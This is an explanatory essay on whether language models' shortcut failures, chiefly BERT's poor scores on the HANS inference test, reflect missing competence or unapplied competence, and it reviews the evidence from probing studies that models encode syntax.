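# Competence and performance in language models' shortcut failures

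## A shortcut failure and the two ways to read it

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict words from large amounts of text. It can learn a shortcut, or heuristic, which is a rule that gives right answers on most of the training examples but is not valid in general. The shortcut can stay hidden until someone tests the model on cases where the rule misleads, and accuracy on those cases can fall to almost zero. Such a failure is open to two interpretations. The model may lack the concept that the task requires, or it may have the concept but not apply it. This difference is usually described as one between competence, a system's capacity to meet a task's standard under ideal conditions, and performance, how well its actual behaviour meets that standard on a given test.

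The dispute bears on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably act as people intend, because some hopes for alignment depend on networks acquiring humanlike concepts. In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth (2020) estimated about a 70% chance that networks trained for prediction end up with a simple internal representation of human values, but only about a 10% chance for the whole path from there to an aligned system. In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith argues that concepts such as honesty are more likely to shape an AI's motivations if it has them early in training. He grants that a system can understand a concept without being motivated by it.

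### Learning to judge what follows from what

A well-studied shortcut failure comes from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. For example, the premise "The actor was paid by the judge" does not imply the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". The judge pays the actor in the premise and the actor pays the judge in the hypothesis, and the first can happen without the second.

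Yet the premise contains every word of the hypothesis in the same order, and adds only "was" and "by". A model that answers that the hypothesis follows whenever the premise contains all its words will get this pair wrong. It would get the pair right if the premise were "The judge was paid by the actor", so a test made up only of pairs like that would not show whether a model was using the word-overlap rule or understood who paid whom.

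Models learn the task from labelled pairs. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) introduced MNLI, the dataset used in the central experiments, in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. They took premises from ten kinds of English, including telephone conversations, travel guides and fiction, and showed each premise to a paid worker. The worker wrote three new sentences: one that must be true if the premise is (label: entailment), one that must be false (contradiction), and one that could be either (neutral). "You outwitted me" followed by "You have never outwitted me" is a contradiction. "Okay well i live in Carrollton" followed by "I have a house in Carrollton" is neutral, since the speaker might rent. The dataset has 433,000 pairs, of which 392,702 are for training.

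The most important model here is BERT, a Google network that Devlin, Chang and colleagues trained in two stages (*BERT*, 2018). The first stage, pretraining, used 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia. The training program picked 15% of the word pieces at random and blanked out most of them, and the network learned to predict the originals from the text on both sides. It also learned to tell whether one passage followed another in the source. Pretraining requires no human labeling. The network could pick up grammar at this stage, because a missing verb is easier to predict if the network tracks which noun is the verb's subject.

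The second stage, fine-tuning, trains the same network further on examples of one task. For NLI, the network takes the premise and hypothesis together, and an added output layer turns its activations into a score for each of the three labels. Training adjusts all the weights so that the right label scores higher. Devlin and colleagues say this takes an hour or less on one of Google's specialised processors. The smaller version of BERT, with 110 million weights, reached 84.6% accuracy on MNLI, where always giving the most common label gets about 36%.

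Fine-tuning gives the model only sentence pairs and labels, not a definition of implication. Any rule that yields the right labels lowers the training error, even if the rule is invalid.

### Three shortcuts and a test built around them

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models trained on MNLI had learned invalid rules of this kind. They focused on three, each of which uses a surface feature of the sentence instead of its syntax, the structure that determines who did what to whom.

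- The lexical overlap heuristic treats a premise as implying any hypothesis built from the premise's own words. It goes wrong on "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors".
- The subsequence heuristic treats a premise as implying any unbroken run of its words. It goes wrong on "The senator near the lawyer danced" and "The lawyer danced".
- The constituent heuristic treats a premise as implying any complete phrase or clause inside it. It goes wrong on "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" and "The actor slept".

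The constituent rule is a special case of the subsequence rule, because every complete clause in a sentence is an unbroken run of its words. The subsequence rule is a special case of the overlap rule, because every such run consists of words from the sentence. All three rules work much of the time. For example, "The lawyer knew that the judges shouted" implies "The judges shouted".

McCoy and colleagues counted how often these rules give the right answer in the MNLI training data. Among the pairs to which each rule applies, the overlap rule is right on 2,158 and wrong on 261, the subsequence rule is right on 1,274 and wrong on 72, and the constituent rule is right on 1,004 and wrong on 58. So a model that always trusted word overlap would be right on roughly nine in ten of the pairs where that rule applies.

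In 133 of the 261 counterexamples, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as with "I don't care" and "I care". A model can handle these by adding a second shortcut (answer "contradiction" when a negation disappears) and otherwise keep the overlap rule. That leaves 128 pairs, or about one in every 3,000 training examples. One of them pairs "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" with "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency".

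The imbalance probably comes from how people wrote the data. Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* that workers saved effort by reusing the words of the premise, which is the quickest way to write a sentence that must be true.

An ordinary MNLI test set has the same imbalance as the training set, so it cannot expose the shortcuts. McCoy and colleagues built a separate test, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). For each of the three rules, they wrote five sentence templates on which the rule gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one. They then made 1,000 examples from each of the thirty templates by filling in different words. A model that relies on the rules will score near 100% on the half of HANS where they give the right answer and near 0% on the other half, which is much more informative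 than a somewhat lower average.

The test's design also rules out some other explanations for a model's failure. Its nouns and verbs combine plausibly in either direction, so a model can't reject a sentence merely for being odd, as it could with "The book read the student". Examples that depend on the grammar of a particular verb use only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI in each of the relevant constructions. It is often unclear whether a failed implication counts as neutral or as a contradiction (the actor might have paid the judge as well), so the test merges those two labels into "non-entailment", which makes 50% the score for guessing. People can do the task, since three linguists who labelled a sample averaged 97%.

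### The scores

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI and tested them on HANS. Three were older designs, chosen because they process sentences in different ways, and the fourth was BERT. The last three columns of the table show percentage accuracy on the half of HANS where the rule gives the wrong answer.

| Model | What it receives | MNLI | Overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
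| DA | Words without their order | 72 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | Words in sequence | 77 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | Words plus a parse tree | 67 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | Words with their positions | 84 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

On the other half, where the rules give the right answer, every model scored 93% or more for each rule. So all four nearly always answered "entailment", whatever the sentences meant.

BERT scored 16% on overlap cases overall, but its scores varied widely by construction. It got 39% on conjunctions (does "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" imply "The actor saw the doctor"?), 25% where a prepositional phrase intervenes and 18% where a relative clause does. It got 0% on plain subject-object swaps, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge", and 0% on passives, the construction in the actor and judge example. This ordering is odd, because the swap is about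 the simplest sentence pair in the test.

A single training run can mislead, however. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times from the same pretrained weights, varying only the order of the training pairs and the initial weights of the output layer. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out MNLI pairs. On subject-object swaps, they scored between 0% and 66%, with a mean of 19%, so the well-known 0% was the bottom of the range and not a typical result. No copy scored above 4% on passives.

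That spread is some evidence about the cause, because the copies that scored 0% on swaps started with whatever in the pretrained network let one copy reach 66%. The evidence is not strong, since 66% is only modestly better than a coin toss.

The basic pattern still appears in recent work. In *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on finding and removing spurious shortcuts, BERT with ordinary fine-tuning gets 84.6% on MNLI but 9.5% on the overlap cases where the rule misleads. BERT is long out of date, and its scores don't show what the strongest current models can do. But at least one small recent model, Google's Gemma 3 1B, gets only about 52% on HANS as a whole in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026).

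### Missing concept or unapplied concept

There was already evidence that BERT had some notion of subject and object, though its HANS scores alone suggest it had none. *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities* (Goldberg, 2019) had tested the pretrained network, without fine-tuning, on subject-verb agreement. An English present-tense verb matches its subject in number, even when other nouns stand between them. Goldberg blanked out the verb in sentences like "the game that the guard hates is bad" and compared BERT's scores for "is" and "are" in the gap.

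BERT ranked the correct verb form above the incorrect one in 97% of about 24,000 Wikipedia sentences with one misleading noun between subject and verb (a plural noun after a singular subject, or the reverse). The figure was also 97% for sentences with four misleading nouns. Goldberg also tested BERT on nonsense sentences, in which other researchers had replaced the content words with random ones of the same grammatical type so that meaning couldn't help. BERT was right on 83% of these, far above chance.

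McCoy and colleagues saw the tension between their result and Goldberg's. Goldberg had tested the same version of BERT on agreement, which requires at least telling the subject of a verb from its object. BERT could evidently draw that distinction when predicting a missing verb, but its answers didn't reflect it when the task was to decide whether "The doctor saw the lawyer" implies "The lawyer saw the doctor". McCoy and colleagues thought fine-tuning was unlikely to have erased the information, because MNLI is tiny compared with the pretraining text. They thought BERT most likely had access to the information, but that the MNLI pairs had given it too little indication of how subjects and objects bear on implication.

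This argument fits the swaps well but is weaker for passives. In "The actor was paid by the judge", "was" agrees with the grammatical subject, "actor", so a network could choose the right verb form every time without representing the judge as the one who paid. The hundred runs are at least consistent with this difference, since accuracy on swaps sometimes rose a long way while accuracy on passives never did.

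Min and colleagues named the two explanations. The Representational Inadequacy Hypothesis is that BERT fails on HANS because its pretrained representations lack some of the syntactic information the task requires. The Missed Connection Hypothesis is that BERT extracts the relevant syntax but does not use it for inference, because so few MNLI examples indicate that it should. They point out that both can be true of a single model, which may never have learned some parts of syntax and may have learned others without applying them.

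A HANS score cannot distinguish between these hypotheses, because both predict the answer "entailment" on every swapped pair. Two older models illustrate the problem. DA receives words without their order, so "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge" are the same input to it. It clearly lacks the capacity to tell them apart, and no amount of training could change that. SPINN receives a parse tree with each sentence, which lays out the structure that separates subject from object, but it still got only 3% on swaps. The information was in its input and made almost no difference to its answers. BERT's score of 0% is consistent with either kind of failure.

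BERT reached 100% on HANS after McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 similar examples to its training data, but this doesn't settle the matter either, since that many examples might teach the syntax from scratch or might merely show that it is relevant. Min and colleagues proposed a sharper comparison. If BERT already represents the syntax and only fails to connect it to the task, then a few examples of one construction should improve its answers on other constructions too. If the representations are inadequate, BERT should need many more examples, and learning one construction should help very little with the others.

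## What competence and performance mean for a language model

Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction between competence and performance into linguistics in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965). Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, describes competence as a speaker's idealised knowledge of a grammar, and performance as what the speaker produces when using it. Limited memory, distraction and slips of the tongue can make speech a poor guide to what the speaker knows.

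Centre-embedded sentences, in which one clause sits in the middle of another, are the usual example. "The dog that the cat scratched barked" is easy to follow. "The dog that the cat that the boy fed scratched barked" applies the same rule once more, and most readers lose track. (The boy fed the cat, the cat scratched the dog, and the dog barked.) English grammar sets no limit on how many times the rule can apply, but people have great difficulty beyond one level of embedding, as *Sparks of Pure Competence in LLMs* notes. Linguists attribute this to memory, because the reader has to remember three nouns until the verbs appear and then match them in reverse order. Given time and a pencil, the same reader can usually work the sentence out.

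Psychologists use the distinction to compare minds that differ in what they can do or say. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of infants, who drop their favourite toys as if they had no idea that things fall. When infants watched puppet shows in which objects either rested on a surface or floated in the air, they stared longer at the floating ones. They apparently expect unsupported objects to fall, and Firestone suggests that they drop toys because they can't control their hands well.

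Other failures do come from missing knowledge, as when an English speaker who has never learned Mandarin fails to understand it. It can take work to tell which kind of failure has occurred. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, but that might be because their vocal tracts are the wrong shape, so researchers tried to teach a chimpanzee called Nim sign language instead. Nim picked up some words and short phrases but never the syntax. Firestone takes this as better evidence of a missing competence than the failure to speak, because the experiment had removed the most obvious obstacle.

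### A definition for machines

Firestone defines competence as a system's underlying knowledge, but a critic might object that a language model doesn't know anything. Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, avoid the word "knowledge". They define competence as a computational capacity to meet a task's standard under ideal conditions, and performance as how closely behaviour matches that standard. For natural language inference, the standard is the correct label for each pair of sentences. The main difficulty is deciding which conditions are ideal.

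A student who cheats can do well on a test without knowing the subject, and a student who panics can do badly despite knowing it. Psychologists call this two-way separation between competence and performance a double dissociation. Millière and Rathkopf observe that researchers readily suspect that a language model's high score hides a lack of competence, but almost never consider that a low score might hide competence. BERT's good results on MNLI pairs with overlapping words look at least partly like the cheating student's, but it is much less clear whether its results on HANS look like the panicking student's.

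A model can meet this definition without working as people do. Millière and Rathkopf contrast a network that has learned a general method of addition, perhaps one very unlike ours, with a system that looks up sums in a giant table. Only the network is competent at addition, because the lookup system fails on any sum missing from its table. By this measure, using the word-overlap rule is not competence at inference, however many MNLI pairs the rule gets right.

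"Competence" also has another use in this field. Blank, Kanwisher and colleagues (2023) distinguish formal linguistic competence, which is knowledge of the rules and patterns of a language, from functional linguistic competence, which is understanding and using language in the world. Both are kinds of competence, and a model's performance could fall short of either.

### What can hide a competence

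An auxiliary factor is anything outside the competence under test that lowers performance on the test. Millière and Rathkopf describe three kinds in language models.

- Auxiliary task demands are extra things that a test requires, as when a model has to state which of two sentences is grammatical and the researcher only wants to know which one it finds more probable.
- Test-time computational bottlenecks are limits on how much a model can compute before it answers.
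- Mechanistic interference occurs when a network has learned a mechanism that solves the task, but some other process in the network disrupts the result.

To tell whether a demand is a real obstacle for a particular system, they also suggest asking whether the failure comes from the parts that explain the system's successes or from other parts. An anxious student's nerves play no role in her right answers, so they count as auxiliary.

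Extending this criterion to shortcuts makes BERT's errors on HANS harder to excuse. The overlap rule is usually right on MNLI, so whatever produces BERT's wrong answers on HANS probably also produces many of its right answers on MNLI. The shortcut therefore looks like part of BERT's method, unlike a bad case of nerves. The exception would be mechanistic interference, in which BERT has a working way of judging implication from syntax but the overlap rule overrides it. In that case, the rule would be an obstacle.

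### Three states behind the same failure

Researchers often say that a model that fails a test may still have a "latent" competence. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), for example, divides capabilities into latent and absent, which is too coarse for the HANS results. It counts a capability as latent if prompting or steering (altering the model's internal activations while it runs) can bring it out, and as absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it.

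The premise "The judge called the lawyer" does not entail the hypothesis "The lawyer called the judge". To classify this pair correctly, a model needs to identify who called whom and use that information in its answer. A model that answers "entailment" could be in any of three states.

- **Absent:** the model's activations do not distinguish the caller from the person called.
- **Unused:** the activations do distinguish them, but the distinction has no effect on the answer.
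- **Masked:** the distinction pushes the answer in the right direction, but something else outweighs it.

Masked information affects the model's scores, while unused information does not. Suppose, for example, that the overlapping words add 5 points to the model's score for "entailment". If the reversed roles subtract 2 points, the information about roles is masked, and if they subtract nothing, it is unused. The model answers "entailment" in both cases, so a researcher who looks only at the chosen label will miss the difference.

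Under the Representational Inadequacy Hypothesis of Min and colleagues, the model lacks the information. Under their Missed Connection Hypothesis, the model has the information but doesn't use it. Neither hypothesis quite describes masked information, which a model connects to the task too weakly.

van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, give a good illustration of the difference between encoding information and using it. In a well-known psychological test, someone moves Maxi's chocolate from a blue cupboard to a green one while Maxi is out, and the question is where Maxi will look for it. A researcher might train a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input, to read off where Maxi believes the chocolate is. If the probe succeeds, the model probably encodes the belief. The researcher could then alter the activations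 so that the encoded belief changes from blue to green. If the model now answers that Maxi will look in the green cupboard, it was probably using that information.

The table sets out what each state predicts for four kinds of evidence.

| State | Probe | Intervention on the activations | Fine-tuning on a few examples | Changed test format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Does no better than a baseline | Finds no such information to change | Little gain, and hardly any on other constructions | The model still fails |
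| Unused | Reads the information | Changing the information leaves the scores as they were | Large gain, which spreads to other constructions | The model succeeds if the new format draws on the information |
| Masked | Reads the information | Changing the information moves the scores, and blocking the obstacle corrects the answer | Large gain, which spreads to other constructions | The model succeeds if the new format removes the obstacle |

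Probes and small amounts of fine-tuning can distinguish absent information from information that is unused or masked, but distinguishing unused from masked information requires an intervention. Changing the format is informative mainly when the model then succeeds, because a model that fails again may have met the same obstacle.

These predictions are for clear-cut cases, and real results are harder to interpret. Van Duijn and colleagues warn that a powerful probe can learn the distinction instead of finding it in the model. Fine-tuning can also teach a model something new. One model can be in different states for different constructions, such as swaps and passives.

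### Which system, and competence at what

In these experiments, "BERT" refers to at least two systems, the pretrained network and the classifier made by fine-tuning it. Only the classifier can answer "entailment". Goldberg's results on subject-verb agreement come from the pretrained network, and the HANS scores come from the classifier.

The hundred copies of BERT all started from the same pretrained network, so that network's competence can't explain why one copy did so much better than another on subject-object swaps. The difference must have arisen during fine-tuning.

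One could also judge the network's design, apart from its weights. Firestone discusses image classifiers that label a cat with an elephant's skin texture as "elephant". Researchers then trained networks on images whose texture no longer predicted the category, and these networks classified by shape. Firestone concludes that such networks could have used shape all along but didn't need to until their training required it. That seems right about the design, but the experiment is weaker evidence about the original classifiers, since they were trained differently. They might have encoded shape and ignored it, or they might hardly have encoded it.

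Newer systems raise the same problem on a larger scale. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that a language model may lack a capacity on its own but show it once programmers add a harness, which is code that calls the model repeatedly and gives it tools and stored notes.

Competence with a concept is also different from competence at a task that requires it. Suppose the classifier encodes who called whom but never uses that information. It then has something like the concepts of subject and object, but it is not competent at inference on these sentences, because it would get them wrong even under the most favourable conditions. So "BERT has the concept but does not apply it" can be true even though BERT lacks competence at the task.

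*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which deals with models that process images as well as text, has a formal method for separating a task from its ingredients. It defines a model's capability on a task $X$ as

$$Cap(X; a) = P(X = 1 \mid do(A = a))$$

Capability here is the probability of success when the researcher fixes the state $A$ of the task's prerequisites. Natural capability is the success rate when the researcher supplies no prerequisites, intrinsic capability is the rate with correct ones, and resilience capability is the rate with false ones. In the judge and lawyer example, the prerequisite would be a statement of who called whom. If that statement raised accuracy from 10% to 90%, the model could evidently draw the inference once it had the roles.

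The method would not show why the model needed the help, though. The statement might supply information the model lacked, or it might prompt the model to use information it already had. The method is also better suited to models that can follow instructions, because a classifier that relies on word overlap might treat the extra sentence as more words to match.

### Whether a consistent error can be a lapse

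People who say "I swimmed yesterday" usually know that the past tense is "swam", and they get it right most of the time. By contrast, BERT makes errors on HANS by answering "entailment" on nearly every pair, as if it were following a policy.

*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a model's stable pattern of performance over groups of similar test items, and counts a stable pattern of failure as a weakness. A single failed item is not enough to diagnose a weakness, because the wording might have been ambiguous, the model's output might vary between attempts, or the scoring program might have misread the answer. By this standard, most copies of BERT have a clear weakness on subject-object swaps.

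A consistent failure doesn't have to mean that a competence is missing. The infants drop their toys again and again, yet they still seem to expect things to fall. Consistency shows that a failure has a stable cause, but that cause can be either a lack of knowledge or an obstacle to using it.

Still, comparing BERT to an infant somewhat overstates BERT's competence. An infant's clumsy hands are separate from its expectations about falling objects, but BERT's shortcut is part of the rule it uses to assign labels to sentences, and that rule is all the competence at inference that the classifier has. Unless the shortcut is masking a better rule, it seems more accurate to say that the classifier learned the wrong rule than that it failed to apply the right one. A stable error in this rule doesn't show whether BERT can tell subjects from objects.

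### The objection that models have no such distinction

Some linguists think that the whole distinction is out of place here. Katzir (2023), in *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, was replying to Steven Piantadosi, who had argued that the success of language models undermines the view that much of language is innate. The abstract of a talk at UQAM (2024), a university in Montreal, states the objection directly: the architectures behind current language models lack the distinction between competence and performance. One way to spell out the reasoning is this:

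1. A failure is a failure of performance only if the system has a capacity that some separate limit keeps it from showing.
2. People have such limits. More time and more memory help a reader with a centre-embedded sentence, and the reader's grammar stays the same throughout.
3. A language model has no such limits to relax, because extra time and memory would not change its answers.
4. So a language model has no competence beyond what its behaviour shows.

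The claim about time and memory is true of BERT, which produces its scores by passing the input once through a fixed stack of layers. It cannot take longer on a hard pair, and running it again on the same pair gives the same scores.

The claim is false of many newer models, which can write out intermediate steps before they answer. Millière and Rathkopf cite theoretical work showing that a transformer, the type of network behind BERT and nearly all current language models, cannot solve many step-by-step problems in a single pass, and that each extra step it writes extends what it can compute. They also describe an experimental model that repeats its internal computation before answering. With more repetitions, it goes from a wrong answer to the right one on the same question. Its weights don't change, and the case is very close to that of a reader who does better with more time.

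A defender of the objection could reply that the gains from extra computation are best documented in mathematics, science and reasoning puzzles, whereas the objection is about grammar. This seems fair, because a model that needs extra steps to do a sum hasn't shown that it has hidden knowledge of syntax. A weaker reply is that a model which writes notes to itself is a larger system. The same is true of a person with a pencil, and the objection depends on counting that person's success as evidence of what they already knew.

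The evidence on grammar itself is mixed. *Sparks of Pure Competence in LLMs* tested four models on centre-embedded sentences. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, stayed highly accurate even at three or four levels of embedding, where people and the other three models did much worse. The study suggests that a model without human memory limits might come close to showing pure competence. If so, the gap between GPT-4's competence and its performance on these sentences would be small. This is roughly the objection's conclusion about language models in general, though here the gap would be small because GPT-4 performs so well.

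In a set of slides, Katzir (2026) pairs the objection with a second one, that a language model only ranks sentences as more or less probable, whereas a speaker also has a sense of which sentences are grammatical. Wang's *Evaluating the Linguistic Competence of Large Language Models* reports some support for this. Two smaller models, GPT-2 and Gemma 2, gave different probabilities to grammatical and ungrammatical centre-embedded sentences, but they did not reproduce the clear-cut judgments of native speakers.

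The objection also takes too narrow a view of what can keep competence from showing in performance. More time would not have helped the infants, and researchers found out what the infants expected by measuring how long they looked. Millière concedes that the obstacles language models face are not quite what Chomsky's followers have in mind, but finds two closer analogues. Interventions sometimes reveal that a model has misrepresented a syntactic feature it can represent, and sometimes several circuits inside a model compete to determine its answer.

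Either of these could affect BERT even though it can't take longer over a question, so the objection does not rule out a performance failure in BERT's case. But anyone who claims such a failure has to identify an obstacle other than a lack of time.

### What it takes to have a capability

AI developers and regulators tend to talk about capabilities instead of competence, and they often leave "capability" undefined. Researchers who do define it often do so by behaviour. In *The Master Key Hypothesis*, a model has a capability if its average score over a range of questions and prompts is clearly above a baseline and survives small changes in wording. This is easy to measure, but by this definition a copy of BERT that scores 0% on swaps lacks the capability. Any ability it has but doesn't show must be classed separately, as a latent capability.

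Philosophers have a different approach, dating from the early twentieth century. On the conditional analysis of ability, a person who would succeed at something if they tried is able to do it. A recent version for language models replaces trying with a condition researchers can test. A model is able to do a task if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at that task. The background conditions include the wording of the prompt and the method of choosing an answer from the model's probabilities. Output is directed at a task, roughly, if it changes when the input changes in a way that matters to the task and stays the same when the input changes in other ways. This does not imply that the model has intentions.

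For inference, the test could use the premise "The judge near the door called the lawyer" and the hypothesis "The judge called the lawyer". Replacing "lawyer" with "doctor" in both sentences should not change the answer, but swapping "judge" and "lawyer" in the hypothesis alone should. A classifier that answers "entailment" in all three cases fails the second part of the test, and the best explanation is that it responds to shared words.

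The classifier's answers on such pairs in HANS therefore don't show whether it can draw the inference, because the right ones are coincidental and the wrong ones were not attempts at inference. Only cases where the classifier responds to who did what can show this, and there may be very few of those among swaps and passives. When there is so little behavioural evidence, the natural next step is to look inside the model.

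The analysis can also be too permissive. If a model's output is never directed at a task, the model trivially succeeds whenever its output is directed at that task. One repair is to require that the right sort of output be practically available to the model, for instance by having a reasonable probability. This works for a model that generates text, which can produce many different answers to the same prompt, but it doesn't help much with a classifier like BERT, which always gives the same answer to a given input.

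For BERT, the nearest substitute is further training. Strictly speaking, fine-tuning produces a new model with different weights, so its success can't be credited directly to the old one. But if very little fine-tuning is enough, that is indirect evidence that the old model already had most of what it needed, and the amount required is a rough measure of how far it was from succeeding.

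## Probing evidence that models encode syntax

BERT turns each word of a sentence into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and recomputes that vector at every layer. The smaller version of BERT has 12 layers and uses 768 numbers per word. A probe takes some of these vectors as input and predicts a property of the sentence, such as which noun is the subject. Researchers usually build one like this:

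1. They take sentences that people have already labelled for the property. In "The judge called the lawyer", "judge" has the label for subject and "lawyer" the label for object.
2. They run the sentences through the model and record each word's vector at one or more layers. The model's own weights stay fixed, so the experiment can't add to what the model encodes.
3. They train the probe to predict the labels from the vectors.
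4. They test the probe on new sentences.
5. They train a second probe on vectors that should lack the information, such as vectors that represent each word without its context, and compare the two scores.

The comparison is essential because a word alone often indicates its part of speech or grammatical role. "Lawyer" is always a noun, and "he" is nearly always a subject.

### Edge probing

*What Do You Learn from Context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) introduced edge probing, in which a probe receives only the model's vectors for one or two marked stretches of a sentence and has to label them. For "Mary pushed John", the probe might receive the vectors for "pushed" and "Mary" and have to label Mary as the one who did the pushing. Because the probe has no other access to the sentence, any information it uses about the context must come from those vectors.

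The table gives F1 scores for the smaller BERT. F1 combines the share of the probe's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels that the probe finds.

| Property | Words without context | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 88.4 | 96.7 |
| Type of phrase | 68.4 | 86.7 |
| Grammatical relation between two words | 80.1 | 95.1 |
| Who did what to whom (core roles) | 74.9 | 93.6 |
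| What a pronoun refers to, in hard cases | 54.3 | 54.9 |

The gains are large for syntax and almost nil for the hard pronouns, which require an understanding of the situation.

The row on core roles is the most relevant to HANS. It covers the difference between "the judge called the lawyer" and "the lawyer called the judge", and it also bears on passives, where subject-verb agreement helps little. But the score is an average over ordinary text, where active sentences far outnumber passive ones, so a probe could do rather badly on passives and still score above 90.

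Some of this information can be recovered from nearby words alone. In extra controls on ELMo, a slightly older language model, Tenney and colleagues found that a probe given only context-free vectors for a word and its two neighbours on each side reached 80–90% of ELMo's performance on grammatical relations and core roles. The full model was clearly better over longer distances. Its score on grammatical relations was only 7 points lower for words eight positions apart than for adjacent words, while the scores of the probes limited to neighbouring words dropped quickly with distance.

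### The structural probe

Edge probing tests one relation at a time. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) asked whether a model's vectors contain the whole syntactic tree of a sentence. In their trees, each word is linked to the word it depends on, and the distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them.

Hewitt (2019), in *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, illustrates this with the sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". It contains the words "the store was out of food" in a row, so a model that used the subsequence heuristic would wrongly conclude that the store had no food. The parse tree gives the right reading because it places "chef" one link from "was", despite the five words between them. "Store" is right next to "was" in the sentence but four links away in the tree, through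 "to", "ran" and "chef".

The structural probe looks for these tree distances in the geometry of the vectors. For words $i$ and $j$ with vectors $h_i$ and $h_j$, it computes

$$d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 = \big(B(h_i - h_j)\big)^T \big(B(h_i - h_j)\big)$$

The matrix $B$ is the only thing that training adjusts. It keeps the directions in the vectors that matter for syntax and shrinks or discards the others, since the vectors also have to encode meaning and much else. Training picks the $B$ that brings the squared distances as close as possible to the tree distances $d_T$, averaged over the pairs of words in each sentence $s$:

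$$\min_B \sum_{s} \frac{1}{|s|^2} \sum_{i,j} \left| d_T(w_i, w_j) - d_B(h_i, h_j)^2 \right|$$

Suppose that $B$ places "chef" at the point (0, 0), "was" at (1, 0) and "store" at (0, 1.73). The squared distance from "chef" to "was" is 1, and from "chef" to "store" it is 1.73², or about 3. From "store" to "was" it is 1 + 3 = 4, by Pythagoras. All three match the number of links between the words in the tree. Squared distances work here because the squared lengths of steps at right angles add up, just as links along a path do.

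Hewitt and Manning scored the probe by linking the words of each test sentence with the smallest total distance and counting how many of those links were in the tree human annotators had drawn. The probe recovered 79.8% of the links from the seventh layer of the smaller BERT and 82.5% from the fifteenth layer of the larger one. Linking each word to the next recovered 48.9%. The best baseline, an untrained network with random weights on top of ELMo's context-free word vectors, recovered 59.8%. Syntax also occupied few dimensions, since restricting the probe to between 64 and 128 of them barely reduced its accuracy.

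These results don't cover every HANS failure, because the links in the trees have no labels or direction. In "The judge called the lawyer", both nouns are one link from "called", and swapping them leaves a tree of the same shape. Hewitt and Manning trained a second probe to estimate each word's depth in the tree, but the subject and object have the same depth. A perfect score on both probes would therefore be no evidence about who called whom, though it would be good evidence about the chef and the store. The edge-probing scores are more useful for telling subject from object.

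### Agreement tests

Agreement tests have an advantage over both kinds of probe because they use BERT's own predictions for a missing verb, so the syntax can't have come from an extra classifier.

Besides the Wikipedia sentences, Goldberg tested BERT on sentences that other researchers had written to test particular constructions, and compared its scores with those of people in the earlier study. When a prepositional phrase separated the subject from the verb, the smaller BERT and people both chose the right verb form 85% of the time. With an object relative clause in between ("the game that the guard hates is bad"), BERT scored 89% and people 85%. With a subject relative clause, BERT scored 84% and people 88%. An older type of network scored between 50% and 57% on the three constructions, which is close to guessing. The comparison with people is only rough, because BERT was given the words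 on both sides of the missing verb and the test items differed somewhat.

HANS also includes prepositional phrases and relative clauses in its tests for the subsequence heuristic, and BERT almost always failed those tests. Yet pretrained BERT can usually find the verb's subject in such sentences, at least when it needs the subject to predict a word.

### Whether the probe did the work

A probe might score well because it learned the syntax from its own training examples. The vectors have to preserve the words of the sentence, and a powerful enough classifier with enough labelled sentences could learn to parse from the words alone. Its success would then show only that the vectors contain the words.

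*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe relies on memorising words. In a control task, every word gets a random label and keeps it in every sentence. "Judge" might always have the label for adverbs and "called" the label for numerals. When the real task is to find which word each word depends on, the control task instead gives each word one of three arbitrary rules, such as always pointing to the first word of the sentence. The probe can only do well on a control task by memorising the label or rule for each word. Its selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

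The table shows the results for ELMo's first layer. Linear and bilinear probes are the simplest kind, and a probe with a hidden layer can combine features in more complicated ways.

| Task | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Finding the word it depends on | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
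| Finding the word it depends on | One hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

The two part-of-speech probes have almost the same accuracy, but the one with a hidden layer is nearly as good at memorising meaningless labels as it is at predicting parts of speech. On the second task, the hidden-layer probe does slightly better on meaningless labels than on syntax.

The errors support this explanation. The more powerful part-of-speech probe often mislabelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, apparently because the probe itself had combined the final "s" with the sign of a name. The linear probe made this mistake much less often. Shrinking the more powerful probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and hardly affected accuracy, so the probe had much more capacity than the task required.

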